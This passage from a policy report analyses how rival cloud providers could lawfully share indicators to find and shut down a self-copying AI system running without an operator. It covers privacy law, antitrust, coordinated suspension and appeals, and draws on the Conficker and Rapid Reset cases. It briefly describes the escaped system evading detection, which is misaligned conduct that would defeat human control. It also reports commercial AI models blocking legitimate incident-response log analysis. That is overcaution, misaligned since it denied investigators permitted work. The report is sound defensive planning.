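So A may tell a competitor the name of the customer who rented the 12 machines, but may not volunteer that name to the FBI unless an exception applies. Congress was more worried about government surveillance than about companies exchanging records. A hub run by a federal agency counts as a government recipient, so without the 2015 Act A would also need an exception to send it an account name. A would not need one to send the name to a hub run by an industry group.

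The emergency exception covers only disclosures to governments, so A cannot use it to send anything to B. It requires A to believe in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. If the system were interfering with a hospital's equipment, A could give files from the machines' disks to the FBI, which could warn B. The exception would be harder to use for a system that only copies itself. The Justice Department has to report how many accounts it learns about through this exception.

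Three of A's four kinds of indicator need sorting into contents or records:

- The IP addresses come from traffic records. A federal appeals court held in 2014, in a case about Facebook and the games company Zynga, that basic address information in web requests was not contents.
- The SSH key is a record if the customer uploaded it through A's control panel. If A copied it from a disk, a customer could argue that it is part of a stored file.
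- The image digest is the hardest to classify. Nobody can rebuild an image from its digest, but B can use the digest to learn exactly which package A's customer was running. No court seems to have decided whether that makes it contents under this law.

A could rely on the exception for protecting its own rights or property, especially while the system is still attacking it. That argument is weaker once A has shut down its 12 machines and mainly wants to protect B. Consent is safer, and a provider can get it in advance through its contract. A customer who wins a case under the Stored Communications Act can recover at least $1,000. Some states also have privacy laws, though these often have exceptions for security and fraud.

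### Legitimate interests in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. It doesn't protect an AI system, but A may not know whether the name on an account belongs to a real person.

Technical indicators can be personal data too. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that a changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has a legal way to identify its user. In September 2025, the court confirmed that data can be personal for the company that sends it but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. B can look up which customer used one of its own addresses, so it should assume that those addresses are personal data.

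A company needs a legal basis to use or share personal data. A can't ask for consent without warning the operator, so it would probably rely on "legitimate interests". This basis has a three-part test:

1. A, or another company such as B, has a legitimate interest in the sharing.
2. The sharing is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

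Recital 49, part of the GDPR's introduction, helps with the first part of the test. It recognizes using data for network and information security as a legitimate interest if the use is "strictly necessary and proportionate", such as to prevent unauthorized access or stop malicious code. But a recital only guides the interpretation of the law, and this one does not name cloud hosts. A still has to pass the other two parts of the test.

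The second part favors sending each indicator only to the providers that need it. If A knows that B holds one of the three addresses, A would have trouble justifying sending that address to nine other providers. A can justify sending the SSH key more widely, because it has no other way to find out which providers need the key.

A's case is weaker if the system attacks nobody, as it is under the 2015 Act. But the GDPR has no fixed list of threats, so A could argue that finding a self-copying program that has no operator is a legitimate interest in itself. A regulator would weigh that interest against the harm to the people the indicators relate to.

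The GDPR also requires A to be able to show how it assessed the sharing, so writing a standard assessment in advance would save time. B normally has at most a month to tell people that it received their data, but it can wait if telling them would seriously impair the purpose of using the data. B also generally can't let software alone make a decision that seriously affects a person, which is another reason to have someone review matches before suspending an account.

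Criminal accusations are riskier to share because private companies may process data about criminal offenses only if EU or national law authorizes it. A report that someone paid with a stolen card could fall under that rule, while a report that a card may have been stolen is more likely to fall outside it because it is about a victim. The most serious GDPR violations can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

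### Data inside a customer's machines

European law also distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions. A cloud provider is usually a controller for its billing records, sign-in logs and other data it collects to run and protect its business. For personal data that a customer keeps on a rented machine, the customer is normally the controller and the provider is a processor.

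If A copies a list of email addresses from a customer's disk and sends it to B, A is no longer following the customer's instructions, so the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use. A then needs its own legal basis and has probably also broken its contract. A can avoid much of this by using the account records first. If A has to search a disk, it should take only the technical details, such as a key without the username at the end.

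This arrangement assumes the customer is a person or company that can give instructions. If the AI system opened the account itself under an invented name, there may be nobody to give them. The GDPR has no special rule for this case, and the files may still contain personal data about people whose machines the system broke into.

### Transfers across borders

The large American cloud providers generally serve European customers through European subsidiaries. If A's Irish subsidiary holds the account, sending the customer's email address to a US rival is a transfer out of the EU and needs a justification beyond the legal basis for sharing.

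The easiest way to send personal data from the EU to an American rival is for the rival to belong to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which American companies commit to European-style protections. An EU court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who challenged it has appealed. Companies can instead sign standard clauses approved by the European Commission, but they also have to assess the laws of the recipient's country, so they should do both before an emergency.

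The GDPR has an exception for a one-time transfer that concerns few people and serves a compelling interest. If A used it for its search, A would have to inform the regulator and the people concerned, and informing those people could warn the operator. A would also have difficulty using the exception repeatedly if the search took several passes.

The transfer rules don't stop A's US business from sending an indicator to an EU rival if the data was never under the GDPR. The rival still has to follow the GDPR when it receives the indicator and searches for it.

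### The sharing arrangements in NIS2

NIS2 is the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity for important industries, including cloud and data center companies. Article 29 requires member states to ensure that these companies can voluntarily exchange information about threats, including "indicators of compromise". The exchange must either aim to prevent, detect or respond to incidents or improve security in some other way. Companies set up a sharing arrangement and notify the authorities when they join or leave it.

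NIS2 also supports relying on legitimate interests. Recital 121 states that security work may require personal data such as IP addresses, domain names and email addresses, though it does not mention payment cards. It also covers information-sharing arrangements, which makes it more useful to A than the GDPR's recital 49.

The EU's definition of a cyber threat also suits A, because it includes any "potential circumstance, event or action" that could damage or disrupt computer systems or harm their users. A self-copying AI system that has not attacked anyone fits this definition better than the US one, which requires an action.

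But Article 29 gives companies no protection from lawsuits. Under the directive, their arrangements should also follow competition and data protection law in full. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and many missed the deadline, so the details may differ between the countries where B and C are based.

### What customer agreements allow

In its standard cloud agreement, Amazon promises not to disclose a customer's content to third parties except to comply with the law or a binding government order. Account information is covered separately by Amazon's privacy notice, which lets the company release it to protect the security of its cloud, its customers or others. The notice specifically mentions exchanging information with other companies to prevent fraud.

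Google's notice for cloud customers also allows it to share account and usage data to deal with fraud and security problems, while its data processing terms limit what it may do with customers' own data. Microsoft's data protection terms for businesses are stricter as written, allowing disclosure of the data they cover only as the customer directs, as the terms describe, or as the law requires.

These terms separate customers' files from account data much as the Stored Communications Act does, though none was written for an uncontrolled AI system. The account that rented A's 12 machines is almost certainly on standard terms, which A can change for all such customers at once. Large companies often negotiate their own contracts, so if the system had broken into one of their accounts, a lawyer would have to read that contract before A released anything from the account.

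A provider that breaks its own privacy promises also risks action by the FTC for deceiving its customers.

### When an exchange between rivals is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others, including agreements to exchange information, under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition overall.

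Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that stops short of an agreement, as when two companies tell each other what they plan to charge and then take that into account. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in March the acting head of the Commission's competition department said that, in cases about pricing software, the department would not need to prove a formal agreement, because evidence of a concerted practice or an information exchange is enough. Companies can defend a restriction if it brings benefits that consumers share, is indispensable to those benefits and leaves enough competition.

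B cannot learn from an SSH key what A charges or plans to build. Competition law becomes a problem when rivals add commercial details to the message or agree on how to treat the customer.

The two US agencies that enforce antitrust law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, already said much of this in their April 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The statement came out 20 months before Congress passed the 2015 Act, so it doesn't depend on that Act staying in force. Under it, the agencies would ask what the purpose of an exchange is, what kind of information the companies share, and whether the exchange is likely to harm competition.

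The agencies expected ordinary threat sharing to do well on all three. Their examples of indicators include file hashes, computer code, malicious web addresses and senders' email addresses, and they also discuss sharing the IP address behind an attack. They don't mention payment cards or a paying customer's registration details. They warn that their analysis depends heavily on the facts, and that companies could use a sharing scheme as cover for fixing prices or dividing a market.

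The statement relies on a letter that the Justice Department sent to the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, in October 2000. The institute planned to let energy companies exchange security information, possibly including real-time information about attacks. The department had no objection as long as the companies limited their exchanges to security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. Cloud providers could copy those limits almost word for word.

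The FTC and DOJ antitrust policy statement offers no safe harbor or protection from liability, according to Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014). It also does nothing to reduce liability under privacy law, according to Braverman's *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014).

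### US guidance in late 2026

The 2014 statement took its method from general guidelines issued in 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. They said the guidelines were no longer reliable, according to Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment On Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations*.

The old guidelines had a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the affected market, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. The three largest clouds together would have been far above that limit, so losing the safety zone changes little for them. Smaller GPU clouds might have qualified for it.

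In February 2026, the Department of Justice and the FTC asked the public what new guidelines should cover. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The 2014 statement is apparently still in use. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said the government was considering whether to update it for AI threats (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). He offered to meet with any leading AI laboratory that had a concern, and said none had asked for a meeting. Providers could also request a business review letter like the one from 2000, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan, but they would have to request it long before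 an emergency.

Most of the recent argument is about whether AI companies may agree to slow down. Such an agreement is much more likely to restrict competition than sharing an indicator is. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which quotes him, presents the 2014 statement as a useful model for sharing technical threats but not for agreements on the pace of development or release dates.

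Most experts on a panel assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a similar view in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Nearly all rejected a special exemption from Congress, but many wanted guidance or quick answers to requests for review letters. One wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the law allows agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

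Guidance can't stop private lawsuits. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Their evidence includes public statements that the companies' leaders made in support of one another on a single day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. Cloud providers can expect lawyers to read their emails about a suspended customer as evidence of an agreement, too.

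### Revealing customers and their purchases

B learns from A's message that a certain customer rented machines from A. B's sales team could hardly use this to compete, since it concerns only one customer, whose machines cost less than $600 a day. But if the providers exchanged 500 messages a month, each with the customer's name, the number of GPUs and the length of the rental, they could work out who buys from whom and how much spare capacity a rival is likely to have.

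B's replies can also reveal too much. A needs to know that B found a match and whether B has new indicators, but it doesn't need to know that the customer spends $40,000 a month with B.

Most of this commercial information is easy to leave out. A can send the key without the bill, and the providers can keep the messages from employees who set prices or sell to large customers. They can also delete old messages so nobody builds a customer list from them. For larger comparisons, a private comparison method would keep innocent customers' records out of the exchange.

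### Agreeing to refuse a customer

A group boycott is harder to avoid, because A wants all the providers to shut down their parts of the system. US courts have distinguished legal from illegal boycotts in cases unrelated to computers.

In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information about contractors who abused a type of contract to get more cement than they were owed. The makers also exchanged lists of customers with overdue bills, but had not agreed on how to treat those customers. In 2011 a federal appeals court similarly rejected a claim against finance companies that had discussed a struggling retailer's credit, because the facts did not suggest that they had agreed to deny the retailer credit.

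Dress manufacturers lost a comparable case in 1941. They had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and enforced the agreement by circulating those shops' names. They argued that they were protecting themselves from piracy, but the Supreme Court found the boycott illegal.

An uncontrolled AI system is a much better reason to refuse service than a copied dress, and a court might accept a narrow enough agreement. But the wrongly suspended software company from the earlier example would be the one suing, and it would argue that a group of dominant cloud companies had shut it out together. The European Commission also regards collective boycotts as restrictions that are harmful by nature, so it would not first have to prove the boycott's effects.

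Providers can reduce this risk if each decides for itself whether to act against a customer. Provider A sends evidence without asking for a suspension. Provider B checks its own records, applies its own terms and writes down its reasons, and nobody punishes B if it takes no action. Lantern's members already follow a similar rule.

If B, C and D all suspend the customer within an hour, that alone doesn't prove an agreement, since each may have seen the same alarming evidence. But a court can infer an agreement if each provider knew of a common plan and went along with it. A rule that every member must suspend an account after two confirmed matches would therefore be risky. A rule that every member must *review* a match within two hours would be much safer, because it doesn't dictate the result of the review.

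### What separate decisions cost in time

Three investigations use three times as much staff time as one. They can run at the same time, but providers that want to act together have to wait for the slowest. Suppose each provider has a 90% chance of deciding within two hours, independently of the others. All three would decide in time in about 73% of cases, and all ten in a group of ten would in only about 35%. A single chain copying itself at the pace in Air and colleagues' experiment would make two more copies in two hours.

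A joint vote might not be any faster. GIFCT's board took almost an hour over the Halle video just to decide whether to open a list. Cloud providers can save more time by sharing better evidence. If A sends the address, the time of the connection and a description of what the program was doing, B's investigator doesn't have to repeat that work. B can also send new technical indicators to C and D before it makes its own decision.

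### A's four kinds of indicator

The table is for cases where the 2015 Act doesn't apply, A's US business holds the account, and the GDPR doesn't cover A's own records. The EU rival still has to follow the GDPR when it receives the data.

| Indicator | To a US rival | To an EU rival | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container-image digest | Yes for a public image, probably for a private one | Yes, since it rarely identifies anybody | Whether the digest of a customer's private image counts as contents |
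| Three IP addresses | Yes, with dates and times | Probably, as a legitimate interest | How far that interest covers a system that has attacked nobody |
| SSH public key | Yes, if it comes from account records | Probably, without the comment at the end | Whether a key that A copied from a disk counts as contents |
| Payment-card record | Only the last four digits and expiry date, after another match and if A's contracts allow it | The same, with a written reason | Whether a report of card fraud counts as data about a criminal offense |

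None of the four needs to include a price, the number of machines or a request to refuse the customer, so competition law should not delay the message in either direction. If A thinks the payment card was stolen, it can report this to its payment processor or the card's issuer, which may be able to stop payments to other providers without A naming the cardholder to them.

If A's Irish company holds the account instead, A needs a legal basis under the GDPR before it sends personal data to anyone. Sending the key to an EU rival could be easier than sending it to a US one, because the data would not be transferred outside the EU. A's lawyers may also disagree about whether the key is personal data. They can settle this in advance by treating every key as personal data, preparing one assessment for all keys, and checking which US rivals have joined the Data Privacy Framework.

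## Acting on a match at several providers together

Suppose A's lawyers approve sharing everything except the card record, and A sends the SSH key, the image digest and the three addresses to B, C and D. B's software finds the key on an account that rents five GPU machines. B has to check whether the match is right, then decide whether to shut the machines down or leave them running while the other providers search.

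### What B does with a match

B first needs evidence that doesn't depend on A's key. Its traffic records might show that one of the five machines received 54 gigabytes from A's network on the day the account opened. If A's records show the same transfer leaving one of its 12 machines in the same minute, each company has confirmed the other's evidence.

If C also reports a match on the key, its report adds little evidence, because C got the key from A too. Researchers who fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009 worried about this kind of double counting. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, describes government briefings that repeated the researchers' findings without credit. Somebody who heard the same finding twice could easily think that two teams had checked it.

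B should save its evidence before it touches the machines. Providers delete traffic records on a schedule, and some delete a suspended customer's disks after a set time. B can switch off these deletions for one account and copy the disks, as far as its contract and privacy law allow. It doesn't need a government request to keep its own records, though a US agency can require it to preserve them for 90 days and can renew that requirement once.

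B then decides what to do under its own terms of service. Standard cloud terms usually let a provider suspend a customer immediately if the customer's machines threaten other systems or the account looks fraudulent. A system that pays its bills and attacks nobody may not meet either condition. B could check whether the system registered with false details, but it is better to change the terms in advance to require a responsible person or company for every account.

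The ways of stopping a machine differ in how much evidence they keep and how likely the system or its operator is to notice.

| B's action | What stops | What evidence survives | Would the system or its operator notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Nothing | Everything, plus new traffic records | Probably not |
| Refuse to rent the account more machines | Growth at B | Everything | Perhaps, though GPU shortages are common |
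| Cut the network connection | Contact with other machines | Disk, and memory while the machine runs | Yes, at the next attempt to connect |
| Pause the machine | Everything | Disk and memory, but many clouds can't pause GPU machines | Yes |
| Shut the machine down | Everything | Disk, if B keeps it | Yes |

When B wants to stop the system, cutting the network connection is usually best. The program keeps running but can't reach anything, and B's investigators can still try to copy what is in memory, such as the model's current instructions.

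B should tell A whether the match was right, what new indicators it has found and when it expects to act. It should also reply if it finds nothing, because otherwise A can't tell a completed search from an unread message.

### How B's reply widens the search

D finds no matches for A's list because its machines use a different SSH key and a rebuilt image. But B's account records list two SSH keys, the one from A's list and a second one. B sends the second key to A, C and D, along with the addresses of its five machines.

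| Round | Who sends | Indicators | What the others find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | SSH key, image digest, three addresses | B finds five machines by the key, and C finds four by the digest and an address |
| 2 | B | Second SSH key, addresses of its five machines | D finds eight machines by the second key, and its traffic records show contact with B's machines |
| 3 | D | Digest of the rebuilt image, two new outside addresses | Nothing more |

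The providers have now found 29 machines. They would have found 21 using A's list alone. A should also check its own records for every returned indicator, since the system may have other accounts on A's cloud that A hasn't found.

The providers can reasonably stop after a round with no new matches, but they may still have missed part of the workload. A provider outside the group may host it, or it may share no identifier with the parts they found.

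Each extra round also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose there is a 95% chance that B's account belongs to the system, an 80% chance that the second key does too, and a 95% chance that D has matched it to the right machines. The chance that all three are right is about 72%. D should therefore look for its own second source, in this case the traffic between its machines and B's.

The most dangerous error is sending out a victim's identifiers. If the system broke into an ordinary company's account at B, the second key may belong to that company's engineers, and searching for it would lead D to the company's own machines. B can check when each key was added and from which address. If the second key was on the account for three years before the break-in, B should leave it out of the message.

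### Acting at once or at a common time

B could cut off its five machines as soon as it confirms the match. This would stop whatever they are doing, and B would not have to explain later why it let them continue. If the machines broke into a hospital while B was watching, the hospital would have a stronger complaint against B than if B had known nothing. Under EU law, a hosting company that knows about illegal activity on its service can lose its protection from liability unless it acts quickly.

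But if B acts before D has searched, B's action may warn the system or its operator, and the key B just sent to D could become useless.

A rough calculation can help B choose. Suppose that acting now leaves a 40% chance of losing the machines at D, and that waiting three hours for D to search cuts the chance to 10%. Waiting allows three more hours of harm but avoids 30% of the harm from losing D's part, so it is worthwhile only if losing D's part would do more than ten times as much harm as one more hour of the system running. B wouldn't know the real numbers, but by this reasoning it should probably act at once against a system that is attacking people and wait a little for one that is only renting machines.

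Waiting is pointless if D isn't searching, so the providers need a deadline. A could propose 18:00 UTC. Each provider would decide for itself whether to act then, because an agreement to refuse the customer could break competition law. Until then, B could watch the account's traffic and refuse to rent it more machines. Any provider that saw serious harm could act early and phone the others at the same time.

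### Conficker, 2009

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. It infected millions of Windows machines, starting in November 2008. Every day, the infected machines computed the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's unknown author had to control only one of those names to reach the machines. Researchers worked out how to compute the lists and began registering the names first, but they needed help from the registries, the organizations that run .com, .org and other top-level domains.

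The Conficker Working Group formed without any authority convening it. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks malicious software, set up a mailing list on January 28, 2009, and Microsoft asked Neustar, the registry for .biz, for help at about the same time. The core of the future group met in Atlanta on February 3, at an already planned conference on domain name system security. The group included competing registries, such as Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, and rival antivirus companies. ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, waived its fees for the names they blocked.

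The worm had been spreading for nearly 11 weeks by then. After meeting, the members worked quickly, and by February 12 they had registered every name the worm would use for the next ten days.

They could do this because most of the core members already trusted each other. One member told The Rendon Group that 80–90% of the people involved had worked on similar efforts. The members pointed the registered names at servers that recorded which computers tried to connect. They stored those records at Georgia Tech, a university they regarded as neutral, and companies could restrict how others used their data. Cloud providers could likewise choose a hub they regard as neutral.

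Trust became harder to maintain as the group grew. On April 1, a new version of the worm was due to start computing 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 top-level domains. The group had less than three weeks to organize registries in more than 100 countries. Its mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams and vetted people again for each team.

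Piscitello (2010) writes in *Conficker Summary and Review* that ICANN had wrong contact details for some registries, and that its contacts at others had no authority to act. Some registries required a court order. Because the worm used a new list of domains every day, even one day's delay could weaken the response. A cloud provider that needs a court order before it can suspend a customer would cause the same problem, so the other providers should find out in advance which members need one.

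Most of the registries cooperated, and April 1 passed without an update to the worm. But the group had failed to register two or three names in March (The Rendon Group gives both numbers), and nearly a million computers upgraded to the new version. The volunteers had to block 250 names a day, or about 11,000 between the start of February and March 17, so even a tiny error rate was enough to let the upgrade through. They mainly blamed human error. Many had other full-time jobs, and several later recommended paying two or three people to handle the daily work.

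The group also failed to clean the infected computers. At least five million still had the worm a year after it appeared, because the registries could cut them off from the worm's author but could not access the machines. Cloud providers are in a better position because they own the servers, but they would still need the customer's help to clean up a hacked account without destroying the customer's work.

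Conficker gives some support for waiting and acting together. Within about a week of the group's public announcement, the author released a version that could receive updates without contacting a domain name. A later version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and in April the author used this to install fake antivirus software. The author could adapt to each visible countermeasure. But the group couldn't have blocked the domain names secretly, since the author could see that somebody had registered them, and waiting would have left the infected machines open to new instructions.

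In an earlier case, in late 2008, the security company FireEye acted alone against Srizbi, another network of hacked computers. It registered domain names before the network's operators could, but it couldn't afford to continue, and the operators regained control after about two weeks.

The Rendon Group based its report largely on interviews with 15 members. Nearly all of them said they had kept the malware's author from controlling the infected machines. They may be right, but the report also notes that the author doesn't seem to have tried very hard to control the machines.

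ICANN later created a procedure that lets a registry ask for a waiver of its contract during a security emergency, even after it has acted. Cloud providers could similarly write emergency exceptions into their agreements with one another, so investigators don't have to negotiate them during a search.

### Rapid Reset, 2023

Three competing providers of cloud and internet services took part in the response to the Rapid Reset attacks. The attackers used HTTP/2, a standard way for browsers to request web pages, to send huge numbers of requests and cancel each one immediately. The target's servers still did much of the work of handling these requests and could become too busy to answer real visitors.

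AWS, Amazon's cloud business, detected the attacks on August 28–29, 2023, and worked out what they were within minutes. The largest attack on Google reached 398 million requests a second, more than eight times the largest it had recorded the year before. A network of only about 20,000 machines carried out the record attack on Cloudflare, which sells protection against such floods.

The companies describe the start of their cooperation differently. *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (Kiner and April, 2023) says Google coordinated a response with other cloud providers and software developers soon after it saw the first attacks, and shared information while the attacks continued. *HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks* (Cloudflare, 2023) says Cloudflare opened talks with other companies after protecting its own customers. Amazon describes working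 with other technology companies on further defenses but doesn't say who brought them together, and none of the three companies mentions a neutral hub.

They also don't explain how they came to trust each other. Their engineers probably knew each other already, because large networks connect directly to one another and their operators have to solve problems together. Amazon says it regularly asks other network operators to help trace attacks to their source. The companies also had a strong reason to cooperate, because the same attackers were hitting all three.

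The companies disclosed the flaw together on October 10, about six weeks after Amazon first saw the attacks. Cloudflare says it restricted the details until then so that as many suppliers as possible could prepare. The attacks continued in the meantime, and since late August Cloudflare had blocked more than 1,100 attacks of over 10 million requests a second, 184 of them larger than its previous record.

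The wait was easier to justify than it would be for A's search, because each company could protect its own customers without waiting for the others, and only the publication needed a common date. In A's search, cutting off B's five machines could warn the rest of the system. Providers can still copy part of the approach by sharing indicators as soon as they find them and agreeing on a time only for the steps that the system would notice.

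How long companies wait also seems to depend on whether anyone is being harmed. Cloudflare's *MadeYouReset* reports that researchers who found a related flaw in 2025 told Cloudflare in May and published it on August 13. Akamai's *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks* reports that nobody had seen an attack that used it. Companies took about three months when there were no attacks and six weeks when there were many. They would need to decide far faster about an uncontrolled AI system.

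The joint response left gaps. The attacks overloaded some of Cloudflare's equipment, and a few of its customers saw errors. According to OpenSSF's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Vulnerability Highlights Need for Rapid Response* (2023), organizations that ran their own web servers might still have work to do after the big companies had protected their customers, and some were still waiting for repaired software. In *CVE-2023-44487*, an email from an Oracle address to a security list for open-source developers, Coopersmith (2023) noted that nobody had posted there about the flaw by the day of the announcement. Eight days later, Coopersmith still found it unclear how the flaw affected Apache, a widely used web server.

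Smaller GPU clouds could be left out of a search for an AI system in the same way. A group of three or four large providers can act quickly because everyone knows whom to call, but it won't find machines at a company it never contacts.

### When the match is wrong

If B and C both suspended the innocent software company whose 50 accounts matched two of A's indicators, the company could lose its website, customer database and backups in the same hour. It might also lose its email, which is the easiest way to appeal. Its customers would suffer too, such as a clinic that uses its booking software.

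The company would have trouble recovering its losses. The 2015 Act may shield A but not B, though B's contract probably limits what the company can recover. Standard cloud contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap damages at about a year's fees. A company that pays B $10,000 a month could then recover at most about $120,000, even if two days offline cost it $1 million.

B should still answer for suspending the customer, because it had the customer's records and made the decision. Otherwise each provider could blame the one that sent the indicator. A should answer to the other providers if it is careless, for example by losing the right to send indicators. The providers could also pay into a fund that compensates wrongly suspended customers without a long argument about fault. This would be fairer to customers, and it might make providers less afraid to act on a good match.

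A court can order B to restore an account, but even an urgent request may take days. In the EU, a hosting company must generally give a customer reasons when it suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. But the EU's rules on internal appeals apply to online platforms that publish users' content, and usually don't cover ordinary cloud hosting.

The Conficker working group is a more encouraging example. It checked each suspicious website before closing it, though it still closed a few legitimate ones. When an owner complained, members discussed the case and soon returned the site, according to The Rendon Group. That account would not include owners who never found out whom to complain to. A registry can also restore a domain name by changing a record, while a company whose cloud machines have stopped may need hours to get its databases working again.

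A fast appeal for cloud customers would need several things:

- B phones the customer's long-standing contacts when it suspends the account, and gives them a number that somebody answers day and night.
- The person who hears the appeal didn't order the suspension and has the authority to reverse it.
- B checks the customer's identity through old records, such as a billing contact it has dealt with for years. A photograph of an ID is weaker evidence, since the system might be able to fake one.
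- While the appeal is open, B restores any machines that matched nothing and lets the customer copy its data under supervision.
- The suspension ends after 24 hours unless a named employee renews it, with evidence from B's own records.

The last rule puts the burden on B, which has the evidence, and prevents a hurried decision from becoming permanent because nobody reviewed it. It could also free a real part of the system if B's staff were overwhelmed. B could reasonably set a longer period for a new account with no history and strong matches.

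A successful appeal at one provider should also lead to a review at every other provider that acted on the indicator. Lantern's published rules don't require this. If B concludes that the software company is innocent, it should tell A, and A should correct or withdraw the indicator. The other providers would then have, say, two hours to review the company's account again, so the company would have to find only one person who could see the mistake.

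## How long the whole search takes

A well-prepared search could take about nine hours from when A finds its 12 machines to when B stops its five. The same search done by email during office hours could take almost eight days. Both totals are illustrations, because no group of cloud providers seems to have published timings from a real search. Two incidents from 2026 do give real timings for some of the slowest steps.

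In the manual version, A's analyst reads the logs, and a lawyer reviews each indicator before A shares it. A then writes to B's abuse mailbox, and B's staff review the match when they are next at work. In the prepared version, A's lawyers have already approved certain kinds of indicator, such as SSH public keys. Software delivers these indicators to B, which has an investigator on call.

| Step | Manual | Basis | Prepared | Basis |
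|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 24 hours | Assumed | 3 hours | Assumed |
| Clear | 24 hours | Assumed | 15 minutes | Assumed |
| Send, until somebody or some software reads it | 36 hours | Measured at Services Australia | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Compare | 4 hours | Assumed | 10 minutes | Assumed |
| Review and act | 100 hours | Measured at Services Australia | 5 hours 30 minutes | Measured at OpenAI |
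| **Total** | **188 hours** | | **9 hours** | |

Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In September 2026 OpenAI emailed it about a security flaw in one of its websites. The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and took the website offline about 100 hours after that, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A weekend accounts for 48 of those hours. Without the weekend, the manual search would take just under six days.

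The prepared time for review and action comes from OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, and at 17:37 OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests that had triggered it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also gives some evidence for the difference in extraction times. The company reports that AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and extracted the indicators in hours, when the job would usually take days, but it gives no exact figure. It first tried commercial AI models, which blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A should have a similar model ready to run on its own machines,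 or it may lose much of the time it hoped to save.

The estimate of 15 minutes for clearing is for a case where nobody has to make a new decision, and an employee only checks that the item is of an approved kind and removes any username at the end of the key. When GIFCT's board had to make a decision about the Halle video, it took 54 minutes. Ten minutes is plenty for comparing a key but may be too short for comparing the addresses, since B might have to search several weeks of traffic records. Most of Lantern's members still look up signals by hand on a web page, which is closer to the manual version.

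Preparation saves 179 hours in this example, and nearly three-quarters of the saving comes from having somebody at B read the message and review the match right away. Faster software saves much less. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI's staff were dealing with a live intrusion into their own company, while the Australians were reading about a flaw in a statistics website. But B's staff may not be very alarmed by a message from A either, at least until they look at the machines.

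OpenAI has since set itself faster targets. Its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes after suspicious activity surfaces, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. If B could review a match and act within an hour, the prepared search would take four and a half hours. However, B has more reason than OpenAI to be sure first, because it would be cutting off a paying customer rather than pausing its own experiments.

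These times cover one round. In the earlier example, D's eight machines turn up only after B finds a second SSH key and sends it out, and a third round finds nothing. If each round starts when the one before it ends, the prepared search takes 21.5 hours and the manual one more than 19 days. B could save several hours by sending out the second key as soon as it finds it, before finishing its own review.

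### How many indicators are still good

A delay matters only if the indicators stop working in the meantime. Suppose an indicator's useful life averages R hours and ends at random, so that one which has lasted a day is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The chance that it still points to the system after t hours is then

e^(−t/R)

where e is about 2.718. The table uses an average life of 24 hours, which is an assumption chosen for the illustration. Nobody seems to have published measured lives for indicators of this kind.

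| Hours | Chance that the indicator still holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 6 | 78% |
| 18 | 47% |
| 24 | 37% |
| 96 | 2% |

Half of the indicators fail within about 17 hours. They last 24 hours on average because a few last much longer. SAFE's draft deadline of four business days is at least 96 hours, so a provider that waited until then to share an indicator would almost always be too late.

If A records a key at the start of the manual search, B compares it with its own records 88 hours later, when the key has a 3% chance of still being good. In the prepared search, B makes the comparison after 3.5 hours, when the chance is 86%.

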